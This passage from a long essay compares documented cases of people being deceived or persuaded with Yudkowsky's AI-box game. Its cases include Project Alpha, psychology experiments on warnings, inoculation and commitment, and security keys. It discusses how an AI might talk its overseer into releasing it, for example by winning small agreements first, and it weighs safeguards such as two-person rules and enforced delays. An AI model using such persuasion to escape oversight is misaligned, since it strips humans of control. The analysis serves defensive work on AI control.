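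Randi also wrote to Phillips under his own name. According to the Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*, Randi listed precautions against cheating and offered to watch the experiments at his own expense. Phillips answered that he could run proper experiments without Randi's help. The table compares some of the advice with what happened.

| Randi's advice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Put out one test object at a time | Spoons and keys usually covered the table |
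| Mark each object permanently | Staff tied on paper labels with string |
| Do not let subjects change the procedure | Edwards got to handle and open a sealed envelope himself |
| Have a conjuror present | Phillips declined the offer |

One of the simplest tricks was to swap the paper labels on two spoons. Staff measured each spoon before and after a session. If Shaw or Edwards switched the labels in between, the two sets of measurements did not match, and both spoons seemed to have changed shape although nobody had bent either.

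A Washington Post report, attached to the CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983), describes several other tricks. In one test, Edwards had to describe pictures inside stapled envelopes, and staff let him take them into a quiet room alone to concentrate. He pulled out the staples, looked at the pictures and put the staples back. Once he dropped a staple in the dark and couldn't find it. Just before the staff opened the envelope, he asked for one more "feel" of it, announced what was inside and ripped it open himself, which destroyed the evidence, and the staff recorded a success.

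In another test, the subject had to bend a metal rod lying in a plastic mould meant to protect it from physical force. The conjurors bent the rod before it went in, held it at an angle from which it looked straight, and then slowly turned it. They made streaks on photographic film by lifting the lens cap when the experimenter looked away.

One night the two magicians got into the laboratory through a window and left bent metal for the staff to find. A colleague in the physics department told Phillips at once that he was dealing with a pair of frauds. In *Macro-PK, Real and Fraudulent*, Phillips (2017) explains why he did not act on this. He was also looking into reports from elsewhere in Missouri that objects moved by themselves at night, inside a locked box in an empty basement. He reasoned that if he took those reports seriously, he had to treat the bent metal as possibly genuine too. His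 reasoning is consistent, but it shows how one doubtful claim can make another look more believable.

There were many other clues. A sceptics' magazine had already reported in 1980 that Shaw failed when tested under controlled conditions. That Christmas, Randi sent Phillips a card showing Randi in a Santa hat, with the message "You'd better watch out."

### What the laboratory claimed

Phillips told the Post that he had at one point been "80 percent sure" that the powers were real, but he was more careful in print. In August 1981 he and his colleague Mark Shafer presented a short paper to the Parapsychological Association, the professional body for psychical researchers. They reported often seeing "apparent" psychokinetic metal-bending by two "apparently powerful" subjects. Phillips (2015), in *The Project Alpha Papers*, acknowledges that he and Shafer added such qualifiers after talking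 to Randi and hearing a rumour that the subjects were tricksters.

The paper qualified its conclusions, but some of its descriptions were wrong. Phillips and three others had each held several keys in a closed fist while Edwards tried to influence the keys, and each found one bent. The paper stated flatly that Edwards "was never allowed contact with the keys". Edwards said he had picked them up and bent them when nobody was watching. A critical reader would have started from a false account of what happened.

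At the same meeting, Phillips showed a film of Shaw and Edwards alongside one from Randi of similar effects done by trickery. He asked for advice and got a hostile reception. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who was in the audience and later analysed the affair in Zetetic Scholar, recalls that people asked Phillips how the two films differed. Randi, sitting next to Truzzi, said he was proud of the parapsychologists for being so sceptical. They had an easier task than Phillips, since they saw the fake version next to the supposedly real one and had not spent weeks with two likeable young men. But their reaction shows that people who believed in psychic powers could still doubt Shaw and Edwards.

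The laboratory then tightened its controls, partly on Randi's advice, and the effects disappeared. It published two papers saying so and stopped testing the pair in 1982. Krippner (2016), in a review of *The Project Alpha Papers*, describes visiting in February of that year as a fellow parapsychologist. A colleague watching through a one-way window saw one of the conjurors apparently handling an invisible thread. The two visitors concluded it was a hoax and told the staff. One staff member replied that the young man often playacted like that. Another said that some people with real psychic gifts also cheated, a view on which even catching someone cheating would not settle the matter.

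Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference in January 1983. *Discover*, the magazine that helped organise it, ran an editorial calling parapsychologists' reports "naive, if not deceitful". Phillips thought this unfair, since the only deceit had been Randi's. He also complained that the coverage focused on the laboratory's early mistakes and ignored its later, properly controlled tests. He said he had a letter in which Randi wrote that he felt no obligation to mention the later tests.

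Much of this complaint is justified. The laboratory stated in September 1981 that it did not claim to have conclusive evidence of psychic ability, and it never published any in a refereed journal. Randi gave Phillips an award in April 1982 for rethinking his methods, but did not mention it when he announced the hoax. Phillips had always described the early sessions as exploratory, and according to Krippner he could cite a letter in which Randi recommended starting with loose controls and gradually tightening them.

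Phillips is less convincing when he presents the affair as ordinary scientific self-correction. Scientists do correct their mistakes, but he had help from rumours, a critical audience and letters of advice from the man who was deceiving him. An impostor who wanted to succeed would not have sent those letters. Without all this help, the laboratory might have taken much longer to tighten its controls.

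### Belief and commitment

Phillips had not accepted Randi's precautions, so he broke no commitment by ignoring them. Shaw and Edwards persuaded him to believe something, but they didn't have to talk him out of a resolution, as an AI-box player must do with the gatekeeper. Project Alpha therefore supports neither claim A nor claim B, which are both about people committed to refusing. It concerns an earlier step, the overseer's judgement that the AI is harmless. An overseer who mistakes a dangerous AI for a harmless one can release it while faithfully following a rule to release only harmless AIs.

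Belief in a hoaxer's powers can be hard to shift. Truzzi calls the psychiatrist Berthold Schwarz the hoax's chief victim. Schwarz wrote a monograph on Shaw's powers and hoped they might help his seriously ill daughter. He withdrew the monograph before publication, but after the confession he still maintained that some of what he had seen might have been genuine.

In a similar hoax in the 1880s, S. J. Davey, working with the psychical researcher Richard Hodgson, posed as a medium and held fake seances for investigators, who wrote down what they had seen. Many described events that had not happened, or described real events in a way that ruled out the method Davey had used. Some also refused to believe him when he admitted the fraud.

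Randi was also fooled by a hoax. In 1983 Dennis Stillings, who ran a small group interested in the paranormal, printed a fake newsletter announcing a $217,000 grant for research on metal-bending. He sent it only to Shaw and Edwards, expecting them to show it to Randi. Randi then gave a mock award to a real company for donating $250,000, although the newsletter named no donor. He knew a great deal about how people fake psychic feats, but that did not help him with a newsletter that matched what he already expected of his opponents.

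### Uri Geller at Stanford Research Institute

Randi modeled the hoax on Uri Geller, an Israeli performer famous for bending spoons. In the early 1970s two laser physicists, Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff, tested Geller at Stanford Research Institute, a contract laboratory in California. Damn Interesting describes one test in which an experimenter shook a die in a closed metal box and Geller said which face was up. He passed on two of the ten trials and was right on the other eight.

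The chance of guessing eight rolls correctly is one in 6^8, or about one in 1.7 million. That rules out luck, but it has no bearing on the probability of a trick, which depends on who handled the box and how closely people watched. The record is poor on both points. Skeptical Inquirer (1983) prints a photograph of Geller opening the box himself, and reports conflicting accounts of whether the ten trials took two or three days or a week. The experimenters said that a magician had studied the film and found no way to cheat, but by one account only one trial was ever filmed, so the film would not rule out cheating in the other nine.

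Geller never managed to bend metal there without touching it, and Targ and Puthoff did not claim that he had when they published some of their results in *Nature* in 1974. The journal ran an editorial criticising their methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). John Taylor, a mathematical physicist in London, was less cautious about the metal-bending. He said that watching Geller made him feel as if his whole framework for viewing the world "had suddenly been destroyed". Skeptical Inquirer (1980) reports that he later tested children who said they could bend metal too, with controls so loose that the children could put the paper clips in their pockets.

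Geller has not confessed to cheating in these tests, so the case against the tests rests on which explanation is most plausible. A conjuror who duplicates a feat shows that trickery could have produced it, but not that it did. Truzzi words a common reply to such duplications as the existence of wigs not disproving the existence of real hair. Project Alpha is better evidence about investigators because its performers have said that they used tricks.

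### A flawed paper and 304 journals

Neither episode gives a failure rate, because only a few investigators took part and they were not a random sample. The journalist John Bohannon came closer to measuring one in *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013). He wrote a paper about a substance from lichen that supposedly stopped cancer cells growing. He sent versions of it, under invented names, to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors a fee. The paper had serious errors that a competent reviewer should have noticed. For example, its graph contradicted its claim that higher doses had more effect.

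By the time Bohannon published his results, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The other 49 seemed to be defunct or had not decided. So 62 per cent of the journals that reached a decision accepted a paper they should have turned down.

Many editors were probably not fooled in any interesting sense, because about 60 per cent of the decisions showed no sign that a reviewer had read the paper. But reviewers at 36 journals pointed out scientific problems, and 16 of those journals accepted the paper anyway. If the editors read the reviews, these acceptances were closer to knowing releases than anything at the McDonnell Laboratory. Nobody had to persuade those editors, though. Acceptance brought in a fee, which may have been reason enough for a bad journal.

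The 62 per cent figure does not apply to scientific journals in general. Bohannon chose many of the journals from a list of publishers suspected of taking money for worthless review, and 82 per cent of these accepted the paper, compared with 45 per cent of those from a more reputable directory. He sent it to no subscription journals, so his results cannot show whether those would have done better.

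### The hospital that expected impostors

The obvious remedy for overly trusting investigators is to make them more suspicious. The best-known evidence on the effect of doing so is a study by the psychologist David Rosenhan, which Truzzi cites as a parallel to Project Alpha. In *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973), Rosenhan reported that he and seven other healthy people had got into psychiatric hospitals by saying they heard voices. They then behaved normally, and staff did not recognise any of them as impostors.

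Staff at a teaching hospital doubted that impostors could fool them. Rosenhan told them to expect at least one in the next three months and asked them to rate every new patient. He later said that he had sent none. For 41 of the 193 patients, at least one staff member was highly confident that the patient was an impostor. A psychiatrist suspected 23 patients, and another staff member also suspected 19 of those.

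The rate of 41 in 193, or 21 per cent, need not mean that individual staff were very suspicious. Suppose ten people (an invented number) rated each patient independently. If each wrongly accused only 2.4 per cent of patients, a given patient would have about a 21 per cent chance of being accused by at least one of them. Like successful phishing attempts, false alarms accumulate as more people are involved. Requiring a psychiatrist and a colleague to agree cuts the rate to 10 per cent, but it would also let more impostors through.

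Later evidence gives serious reasons to doubt Rosenhan's account. The journalist Susannah Cahalan spent years checking the study for *The Great Pretender* (2019). She found hospital notes showing that he had reported much worse symptoms than his article admitted, including suicidal thoughts, which would make the decision to admit him reasonable. She traced two other participants but could not find the other six he described, and she suspected that he had invented some of them. One of the two she found had enjoyed his stay in hospital, and Rosenhan had left him out of the results.

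Cahalan's findings mainly concern the first part of the study, but the second part also depends on Rosenhan's word. He did not name the hospital, and no independent record of the ratings has turned up, so the figure of 41 cannot safely be used as a measured rate of false alarms. Even if it is accurate, nobody measured how many patients the staff would have suspected without the warning. At least three people, including Rosenhan, did get into hospital on invented symptoms, which shows that psychiatrists could be deceived, but not how easily.

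### How well people detect lies

The general point about false alarms does not depend on Rosenhan, because there is much better evidence on how well people tell lies from truth. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 research reports covering more than 24,000 judges. Most had watched or listened to people who were lying or telling the truth, with no special equipment or other evidence. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They recognised 61 per cent of the true statements but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

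People whose work involves detecting lies, such as police officers and psychiatrists, did no better than anyone else. Training seems to help a little. Valerie Hauch and colleagues combined 30 controlled studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* and found an average gain of about a third of a standard deviation. Trainees got better at recognising lies and hardly changed at recognising truths, so the gain didn't come only from accusing more people. Lessons about what people say helped more than lessons about their gestures and expressions.

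These experiments are somewhat unfair to the professionals, because the lies were often trivial and the judges could not ask for documents or check a story against the facts, as a detective would. But Phillips was in a similar position when he relied on his impression of Shaw and Edwards, who he says were "unfailingly polite". Based on these figures, he would probably have done little better than guess if he had judged them by their manner.

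Even a fairly good judge will make many false accusations if liars are rare. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 people who approach an organisation are impostors, and that staff judge them with the accuracy Bond and DePaulo found:

| | Impostors | Honest people |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 | 990 |
| Staff accuse | 5 | 386 |
| Staff believe | 5 | 604 |

Only about one accusation in 80 would be correct, and half the impostors would still get through. No help desk or hospital could turn away 39 per cent of honest people for long. Staff would soon learn to ignore their suspicions, much as Clorox's agents may have learned to skip a check that almost every caller would have passed.

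After Project Alpha, Randi announced that a second project was already under way. Truzzi reports that psychical researchers then began to suspect one another and that some postponed their work. He also heard that a British university had returned most of a gift of about $5,000 because a researcher wrongly feared it was one of Randi's traps. Such a vague warning can make people suspicious without helping them decide whom to suspect. Experiments on forewarning test how well more specific warnings work.

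### Knowing where the trick could be

Phillips, Targ and Puthoff were competent physicists, but physics had not prepared them for this work. A faulty instrument may mislead a physicist, but a conjuror can also wait until the physicist is not paying attention, and can switch to another trick when one is going badly. Randi had the advantage of knowing specific methods of cheating and the precautions that would block them. For example, permanent marks on the spoons would have stopped the label trick even if Phillips had trusted Shaw and Edwards completely.

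The Scottish parapsychologist John Beloff and his associate Deborah Delanoy took this approach with a young man who said he could bend metal inside a sealed cube. He took the cube home and brought it back with the metal bent. Krippner quotes Delanoy's account of what followed. She and her colleagues found no sign of tampering, so they sent the cube to Randi, who told them that someone had taken it apart and put it back together. Once they knew this, they could see how it had been done. Randi then made an identical cube tamper-proof and supplied a second protected object, and the young man never managed to bend the metal in either.

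## Experiments on warnings, inoculation and prior commitment

Randi could tell psychical researchers which tricks to look for, but a gatekeeper about to argue with an AI may know only that it will try to change his mind. Psychologists have tested whether it helps to get such a warning, to rehearse answers to the other side's arguments, or to make a promise beforehand. All three seem to help, but most of the experiments on warnings and rehearsal measured people's opinions after a short message, not their actions after hours of argument.

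### Inoculation against arguments

In the early 1960s William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. Someone who has never heard a belief challenged will be very confident of it but have no practice in defending it. McGuire compared this to growing up in a germ-free environment and then encountering a virus. His remedy was inoculation, which means exposing people to weakened arguments and their refutations so that they resist stronger arguments later.

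In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) chose four beliefs about health that students took for granted, such as the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year. He told 168 students that they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking, and had them underline the main points in passages of about 600 words. Some passages attacked one of the beliefs with two arguments.

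Before an attack on a belief, students read a passage supporting it, a passage refuting two arguments against it, both, or neither. One refutation answered the objections that yearly check-ups would overload medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. The attack then used either those objections or two new ones, that check-ups encourage hypochondria and that they lead people to put off seeing a doctor until the next appointment.

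Afterwards the students rated their agreement with each belief on a scale from 1 to 15. With no passages, the average was 12.44. The table gives the averages after an attack.

| Preparation | Attack used the refuted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.94 |
| Support only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Support and refutation | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Arguments against a belief lowered unprepared students' average score by 2.5 points. Refuting the same arguments beforehand prevented almost 90 per cent of that loss, but refuting different arguments prevented almost none of it. Combining refutation with arguments supporting the belief prevented about half of the loss from new arguments.

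The supporting passage alone made students more confident, raising the average to 13.48 when no attack followed, but it gave them little protection against an attack. A gatekeeper who prepares by reviewing all the reasons to keep an AI confined may likewise feel much safer than he is.

The failure to protect against new arguments would be the most worrying result for a gatekeeper, who can hardly rehearse answers to arguments that only a more intelligent mind would think of. But this failure may be unusual. McGuire had found good protection against new arguments in two earlier studies, which left two days or a week between the refutation and the attack. He suggested that people needed that time to think of further support for their beliefs.

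Later research is more encouraging. Across several dozen experiments, inoculated people resisted persuasion better than people given no preparation, by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations. Refuting arguments different from the ones people later faced worked about as well as refuting the same ones. Waiting a few days before the persuasion attempt made no difference, which counts against McGuire's explanation, and the protection declined after about two weeks.

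The unprepared students averaged 9.94 after the attack, which is above the midpoint of the scale, so on average they still leaned towards the belief. They had no duty to defend it and did not know that anyone was trying to persuade them. McGuire warned against applying his results to controversial beliefs or to pressure from friends or an authority figure in the room.

He also gave some students the defence after the attack instead of before it, and it worked equally well. The average was 12.31 for the arguments it refuted. A late defence would not help a gatekeeper who had already released an AI, but this result is a good reason to make him wait between hearing the argument and acting on it, so that somebody else has time to answer it.

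### What a warning adds

Forewarning means telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade or deceive them. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments in which researchers warned people no more than 15 minutes before a message they were likely to disagree with. In 17 studies that measured opinions after the message, warned people moved 0.38 standard deviations less towards it than unwarned people did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.48). In 16 of the 17, the warning increased resistance.

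An effect of 0.38 means that the average warned person was less persuaded than about 65 per cent of the unwarned. Suppose that half of unwarned gatekeepers would give in, and that gatekeepers give in when their degree of persuasion, which follows a bell curve, passes a fixed point. A warning of average strength would then cut the share who give in to about 35 per cent. On the same assumptions, the fall in compliance from 62.5 to 37 per cent in the key trial at Twente corresponds to an effect of about 0.65.

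Warnings worked much better on subjects that mattered to people personally. In six experiments that varied this, for example by saying that a new university policy would take effect soon or only years later, the effect was 0.92 for people with something at stake and almost zero for the rest. The 0.92 may be too high, because the two largest effects, both above 2, came from experiments with only 10 and 20 people per group. One of the six also found more resistance on the less important topic. Still, the result suggests that people who play an AI-box game for $10 may underestimate how strongly they would resist if the danger were real.

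Warnings seem to help people resist persuasion by prompting them to prepare an answer. In two experiments published in 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo warned students that they would hear an argument for a proposal and had them write down their thoughts beforehand. The students thought of objections to the argument and support for their own position. Wood and Quinn report that these students ended up more opposed to the proposal than students who had heard no argument.

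Other experiments fit this explanation. The benefit of a warning disappeared when researchers kept people busy with another task between the warning and the message. On topics that people cared about, a delay of two to ten minutes increased resistance by a further 0.34 standard deviations. A caller who keeps a help desk agent talking may therefore be taking away the time in which a warning would work. AI-box gatekeepers have a big advantage because they can spend days preparing.

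A warning rarely makes people immune to a persuasive message. In seven studies, warned people who heard the message still moved 0.21 standard deviations towards it, compared with people who received neither warning nor message. Adding this to the estimated reduction from warnings suggests that an unwarned person would have moved about 0.59, so the warning removed roughly two thirds of the effect. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different sets of studies.

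Some warnings temporarily weaken people's resistance to persuasion. In 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. The shift was 0.71 when they expected an expert and about zero when they expected someone like themselves. Wood and Quinn think people change their opinions early to avoid feeling gullible later.

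Telling overseers how persuasive an AI is seems unlikely to make them much easier to persuade. Warnings led some people to agree more with a message before they heard it, but that agreement disappeared if researchers cancelled the message, and people who cared about the topic came to agree less. Once people had heard the message, warnings usually made them more resistant to it.

### Warnings about fraud

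Most of these experiments tested students minutes after a warning, whereas real warnings have to last. At Twente, staff warned two weeks earlier installed a caller's software about as often as unwarned staff, although the groups were tiny. A larger field experiment, published in 2014 by Susanne Scheibe and colleagues, had more encouraging results. They telephoned past fraud victims to warn them, and two or four weeks later a former telemarketer called the victims with a mock scam.

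Some people were warned about the scam they later faced, and others about a different one. Both warnings reduced outright acceptance. People warned about the same scam were more likely to refuse flatly rather than just sound doubtful, but their warning lost some of its effect between the second and fourth weeks, while the warning about a different scam did not. Perhaps people forget the details of a trick sooner than the general lesson that callers may be dishonest.

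Jeremy Burke and colleagues reported in 2022 that short online lessons made people less interested in fraudulent investments, but after six months the benefit remained only among those who had received a reminder at three months. An overseer who works with an AI every day would therefore probably benefit from regular refreshers. It is harder to say how often he would need them, because none of these people faced the same persuader day after day.

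People may also ignore a warning because they think it applies to others. Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues examined this in experiments published in 2002. They taught students to distinguish advertisements that quoted real experts from those that used impostors, such as an actor dressed as an authority on the product. The lesson made the dishonest advertisements less persuasive and the honest ones more persuasive, which is better than making students more suspicious of all advertisements.

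In their last experiment, the researchers told some students that everyone is vulnerable to such tricks. They had others judge a dishonest advertisement, then pointed out that anyone who had found it at all convincing had been fooled. Only students who had seen their own mistake became clearly more resistant. Similarly, people who learned that 65 per cent of Milgram's volunteers had obeyed to the end did not change their predictions about how they themselves would behave.

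The phishing tests are a reason not to expect too much from this method. The Californian employees in the training groups saw their own vulnerability as soon as they fell for a simulated email, yet the training barely reduced later failures. The students had just learned a specific rule and soon had a chance to apply it, whereas the employees received their next test about a month later, in the middle of other work.

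Sagarin's result also bears on the AI-box game, because Yudkowsky wanted opponents who were sure that no AI could persuade them. If such confidence leaves people less prepared, he was recruiting some of the easier targets among people with a firm opinion. A gatekeeper who has lost a practice game might do better in the next, but nobody has tested this with enough players to tell.

### Promising to watch a radio

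The warnings told people what to expect but did not ask them to promise anything. The psychologist Thomas Moriarty tested the effect of a promise at Jones Beach, New York, in the summer of 1972. A researcher spread a blanket near a stranger, turned on a portable radio and after a while walked away. A second researcher then took the radio.

Before leaving, the owner asked some of the strangers to watch the radio and asked others only for a light or another small favour. According to the usual account, 19 of the 20 people who had agreed to watch it tried to stop the thief, compared with 4 of the 20 who had not. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 75 to 100 per cent and 6 to 44 per cent, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

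Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, reports that the people who had promised were more likely to notice the theft and, if they noticed it, more likely to act. He got a similar result in New York cafeterias, where the thief took a suitcase. His explanation is that bystanders are often torn about whether to intervene, and that a promise makes the decision simpler.

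A prior commitment's effect on attention may be as useful as its effect on resolve. About half of the nurses who obeyed Dr Smith had not noticed that the dose was too high. A nurse who had promised a colleague that morning to check every dose against the label might have noticed, even without becoming braver about contradicting doctors.

A promise doesn't always produce action, though. Austin (1979), in *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, staged thefts in front of college students sitting alone in a corridor. A preliminary test showed that hardly anyone would intervene without first agreeing to watch the belongings, so Austin had every student agree first. Women then often intervened whatever the thief took, while men did so often only when the loss was serious, such as an electronic calculator rather than folders.

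The men in the low-loss condition had made the same promise as everyone else, so how much harm they expected must have influenced whether they kept it. Hal Finney raised a similar doubt about the first AI-box players when he asked what they imagined would happen if they let the AI out. A player who types the release knows that no AI will actually escape, and may feel about as guilty as someone who lets a stranger walk off with a folder.

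These experiments are the best evidence for the proposer's claim that "I can always just say no". Ordinary people kept a casual promise to a stranger, most of them at the risk of a confrontation. But the thief took the radio without trying to talk them out of the promise, so they never had to weigh it against an argument for breaking it. Moriarty's results show that a commitment can get people to act, but not that it survives persuasion.

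### Small agreements that lead to larger ones

Persuaders can use commitment too. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, of Stanford University, published two experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a persuader makes a small request before a large one. In one experiment, they phoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could come to their homes for two hours and list all their household products. Fifty-three per cent of the women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier agreed, compared with 22 per cent of those who had received no earlier call.

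In the second experiment, a researcher asked householders to put up a large, ugly sign in their front garden telling motorists to drive carefully. Of those approached for the first time, 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Even an unrelated first favour, such as signing a petition to keep California beautiful, raised the rate to nearly half.

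Freedman and Fraser decided at random who would receive the small request, so the women who complied later were not just more obliging to begin with. The Clinton prison escape left open whether Joyce Mitchell's early favours changed her or only revealed what she was like. The experiment indicates that small favours can change people. They may well have changed her, but Matt also had plenty of opportunity to pick someone who already bent the rules.

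Later experiments have produced much weaker results. A 1983 review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. A persuader therefore cannot usually expect a rise as large as the one from 17 to 76 per cent.

A related technique, the low-ball, gets people to agree to something before they know everything it involves. In a study published in 1978, Cialdini, Cacioppo and colleagues phoned students to ask them to take part in an experiment. When the caller said at once that it started at 7 a.m., 31 per cent agreed and 24 per cent turned up. When the caller first got the student's agreement and only then mentioned the time, 56 per cent agreed and 53 per cent turned up.

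The low-ball effect seems to come partly from a feeling of obligation to the person who asked. Burger and Petty found in 1981 that the technique did not work when a different person made the second, more demanding request. An AI-box gatekeeper talks to the same partner throughout, so obligations could build up. The AI might first get the gatekeeper to agree that it would be wrong to imprison a harmless being, and only later say that it is harmless itself.

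The householders and students had no reason to refuse except inconvenience, so these experiments cannot show how often small agreements lead people to break a duty. The AI-box rules also make it easy to back out, because only a deliberate release counts. A gatekeeper who knows the technique can treat each request as if it were the first, although Mitchell's later refusals suggest that people can do this without training.

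### Taking away the power to give in

Precommitment means binding oneself in advance, either by resolve alone or by an arrangement that makes it impossible to give way. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he blocked his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast. A warning and a firm resolution would not have saved him, because the song persuaded him completely. He ordered the crew to untie him, but they rowed on.

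The best-measured example of such an arrangement in computer security is the hardware security key, a small device that an employee plugs into a computer or holds against a phone to log in. It contains a secret number that never leaves the device. When the employee logs in to a website, the key uses this number to sign a message that includes the site's actual address. A counterfeit site has a different address, so a signature made for it won't work on the real site.

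An employee fooled by the counterfeit page still can't give the intruder a usable login, whereas a code sent by text message could be read out over the phone. In 2019, Google and academic researchers compared several such protections using attempts to break into Google accounts. The table shows the share of attempts each one blocked.

| Protection | Mass phishing | Attacks aimed at one person |
|---|---|---|
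| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% |

Google sells security keys, and people who choose to use one may be more careful than others, so the comparison is imperfect. But the way the keys work gives good reason to expect a large difference. Google also required its own staff, more than 85,000 people, to use keys from early 2017, and said in 2018 that it had confirmed no takeover of a work account since then. No training programme in the phishing studies had results close to this.

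Security keys prevent employees from giving a login away by mistake, but they do very little to stop an employee who knowingly helps an intruder, because that employee can log in and hand over the computer. A help desk agent who can register a new key for a caller can also still let an intruder in.

Call-backs have the same limit. A bank employee who receives an unusual request by phone can hang up and call the customer on a number already on file, which defeats most impostors however convincing they sound. Shan Hanes would have passed the check because he was the chief executive. An AI asking its overseer for release isn't pretending to be anyone else, so a call-back would reveal nothing.

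Preventing a knowing release requires a different safeguard, such as a two-person rule, under which nobody can act alone. The rule adds little if the second person works for the first, as at Heartland Tri-State, or hears only the persuader's side. A second overseer would be much harder to win over with the same conversation if they had never talked to the AI and had to hear the case against release from somebody else.

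Another safeguard is an enforced delay, which leaves the decision with the same person but gives him time to recover from the conversation. McGuire found that refuting an attack on a belief after it was made could restore most of the belief. Tuxedage's opponent, who released the AI and later no longer stood by the decision, might have kept it in if the release had not taken effect until the next day. A delay would help less against a persuader who can return every day.

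Any such arrangement has a drawback, because a gatekeeper must be able to grant proper requests as well as refuse improper ones. An organisation that never wants to release an AI can destroy the means of doing so, but one that may want to release it later needs someone who can decide when. A two-person rule and a delay still allow release, while making it less likely that a single conversation will decide it.

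### What the AI-box rules leave to the gatekeeper

The AI-box rules forbid most of these arrangements, or make them useless, but leave the gatekeeper free to prepare and resolve as he likes.

| Defence | Under the AI-box rules |
|---|---|
| Expecting persuasion and rehearsing answers | Allowed |
| Stating one's resolve in public beforehand | Allowed |
| Staking money on refusing | Allowed if both players agree |
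| Needing a second person's approval | Forbidden |
| Waiting a week before deciding | The players skip ahead a week |
| Checking with someone outside | Only with imaginary friends |
| A lock the gatekeeper cannot open | Forbidden, since he has sole power over the release |

Yudkowsky had a good reason for these restrictions. The proposer in his dialogue was relying on a person's will, and a game in which a committee protected the player would not have tested that. But a laboratory has no reason to accept the same restrictions, so a gatekeeper who loses the game may still be safe enough as one of several people who must approve a release.

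Staking money commits a gatekeeper more firmly than resolve alone, but it doesn't bind him, because he can still release the AI and lose the money. Yudkowsky's three games for higher stakes are too few to show whether this helps. Finney suggested questioning gatekeepers in public beforehand, which would add a promise to other people, and Moriarty's sunbathers kept theirs remarkably well. An experimenter could randomly assign AI-box gatekeepers to make such a promise or not, and count the releases in each group.

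## What the cases share and how they compare with the role-play

An AI-box gatekeeper knows who is asking, what the request is and that he ought to refuse it. None of the gatekeepers in the other cases was in quite that position. The table compares their cases with Yudkowsky's five games to show the differences.

| Case | Prior commitment | Forewarned | Length of contact | Kind of release | Failures counted | Success rate |
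|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing tests at UC San Diego Health | Vague duty to avoid bad links | By a yearly course | One email at a time | Deceived | Yes | 12.7% per email; 56% of staff over eight months |
| Office keys at Twente | None, or a recent warning | Some staff | Minutes | Deceived | Yes | 59% unwarned, 37% warned |
| Nurses and an improper drug order | Written rules, often ignored | No | One phone call | Deceived or mixed | Yes | 95% in 1966, 11% in 1977 |
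| Hoax calls to restaurants | Disputed | Disputed | Up to several hours | Deceived | No | Unknown |
| Clorox's help desk | Written rule, apparently lapsed | Unknown | At least five calls in a day | Deceived | No | Unknown |
| Clinton prison | Known duty | By staff training | At least six months | Knowing (Mitchell) | No | Unknown, probably very low |
| Heartland Tri-State Bank | Known duty | By a neighbour, near the end | Seven months | Mixed | No | Unknown |
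| Unification Church workshops | None | By the church's reputation | A weekend or more | Mostly knowing | Yes | 8–10% joined |
| Project Alpha | None | By Randi's letters | About two years | Deceived | No | Unknown |
| Yudkowsky's AI-box games | Declared resolve | Yes | Two hours or more | Knowing | Yes | 3 of 5 |

Outside the games, researchers who counted failed attempts mostly studied people who were tricked into a release. The workshops are the exception, but their guests had no commitment to break. An employee at Clinton knowingly broke a duty, but nobody counted the failed attempts there. So there is no success rate outside the games for talking a committed person into a knowing release, which is what the AI-box experiment is about.

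### How the persuaders got their way

Most of the persuaders in these cases misled the gatekeeper about what was happening or claimed authority they did not have, while Richard Matt relied mainly on affection and favours. In most cases the persuader never argued that the gatekeeper should break a rule.

The workshops came closest to open argument, and they have one of the lowest success rates in the table.

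These cases provide little evidence about how well people resist a persuader who has to rely on argument. Criminals use whatever method is easiest, and someone who can get a password by asking for it has no reason to argue. An AI that cannot hide what it is, or pose as anyone's boss, may have to rely on argument much more.

Success also depended heavily on the request, so a figure such as 12.7 per cent partly reflects which emails the hospital picked. The same probably applies to the chat games. A commenter on Tuxedage's account pointed out that people who read a log and see through its tactic tend to assume they could beat the player, but the player might have used a different tactic on them.

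In the studies of office keys and drug orders, people were bad at predicting whether they would refuse, but those studies questioned one group and tested another. In the chat games, the same person sometimes makes the prediction and then takes the test, as datawitch did in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

Some readers of that account were just as confident. One offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000, or up to ten times as much at the same odds, that no AI player could get past him. At those odds he would make money if he lost fewer than one game in 11. That may well be a good bet, since Tuxedage calls wins by the AI "the exception rather than the norm", but a gatekeeper who will probably win can still lose.

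Many of the persuaders could also choose their targets. Matt, the fraudsters and the restaurant caller could drop anyone who resisted and try someone else, so they could succeed even if they were unlikely to persuade any particular person.

### The best case for each kind of evidence

The public record has the advantage that anyone can check it. It includes court files, an official inquiry into a bank failure and controlled trials with thousands of participants. The stakes were also real, since Hanes and Mitchell both went to prison.

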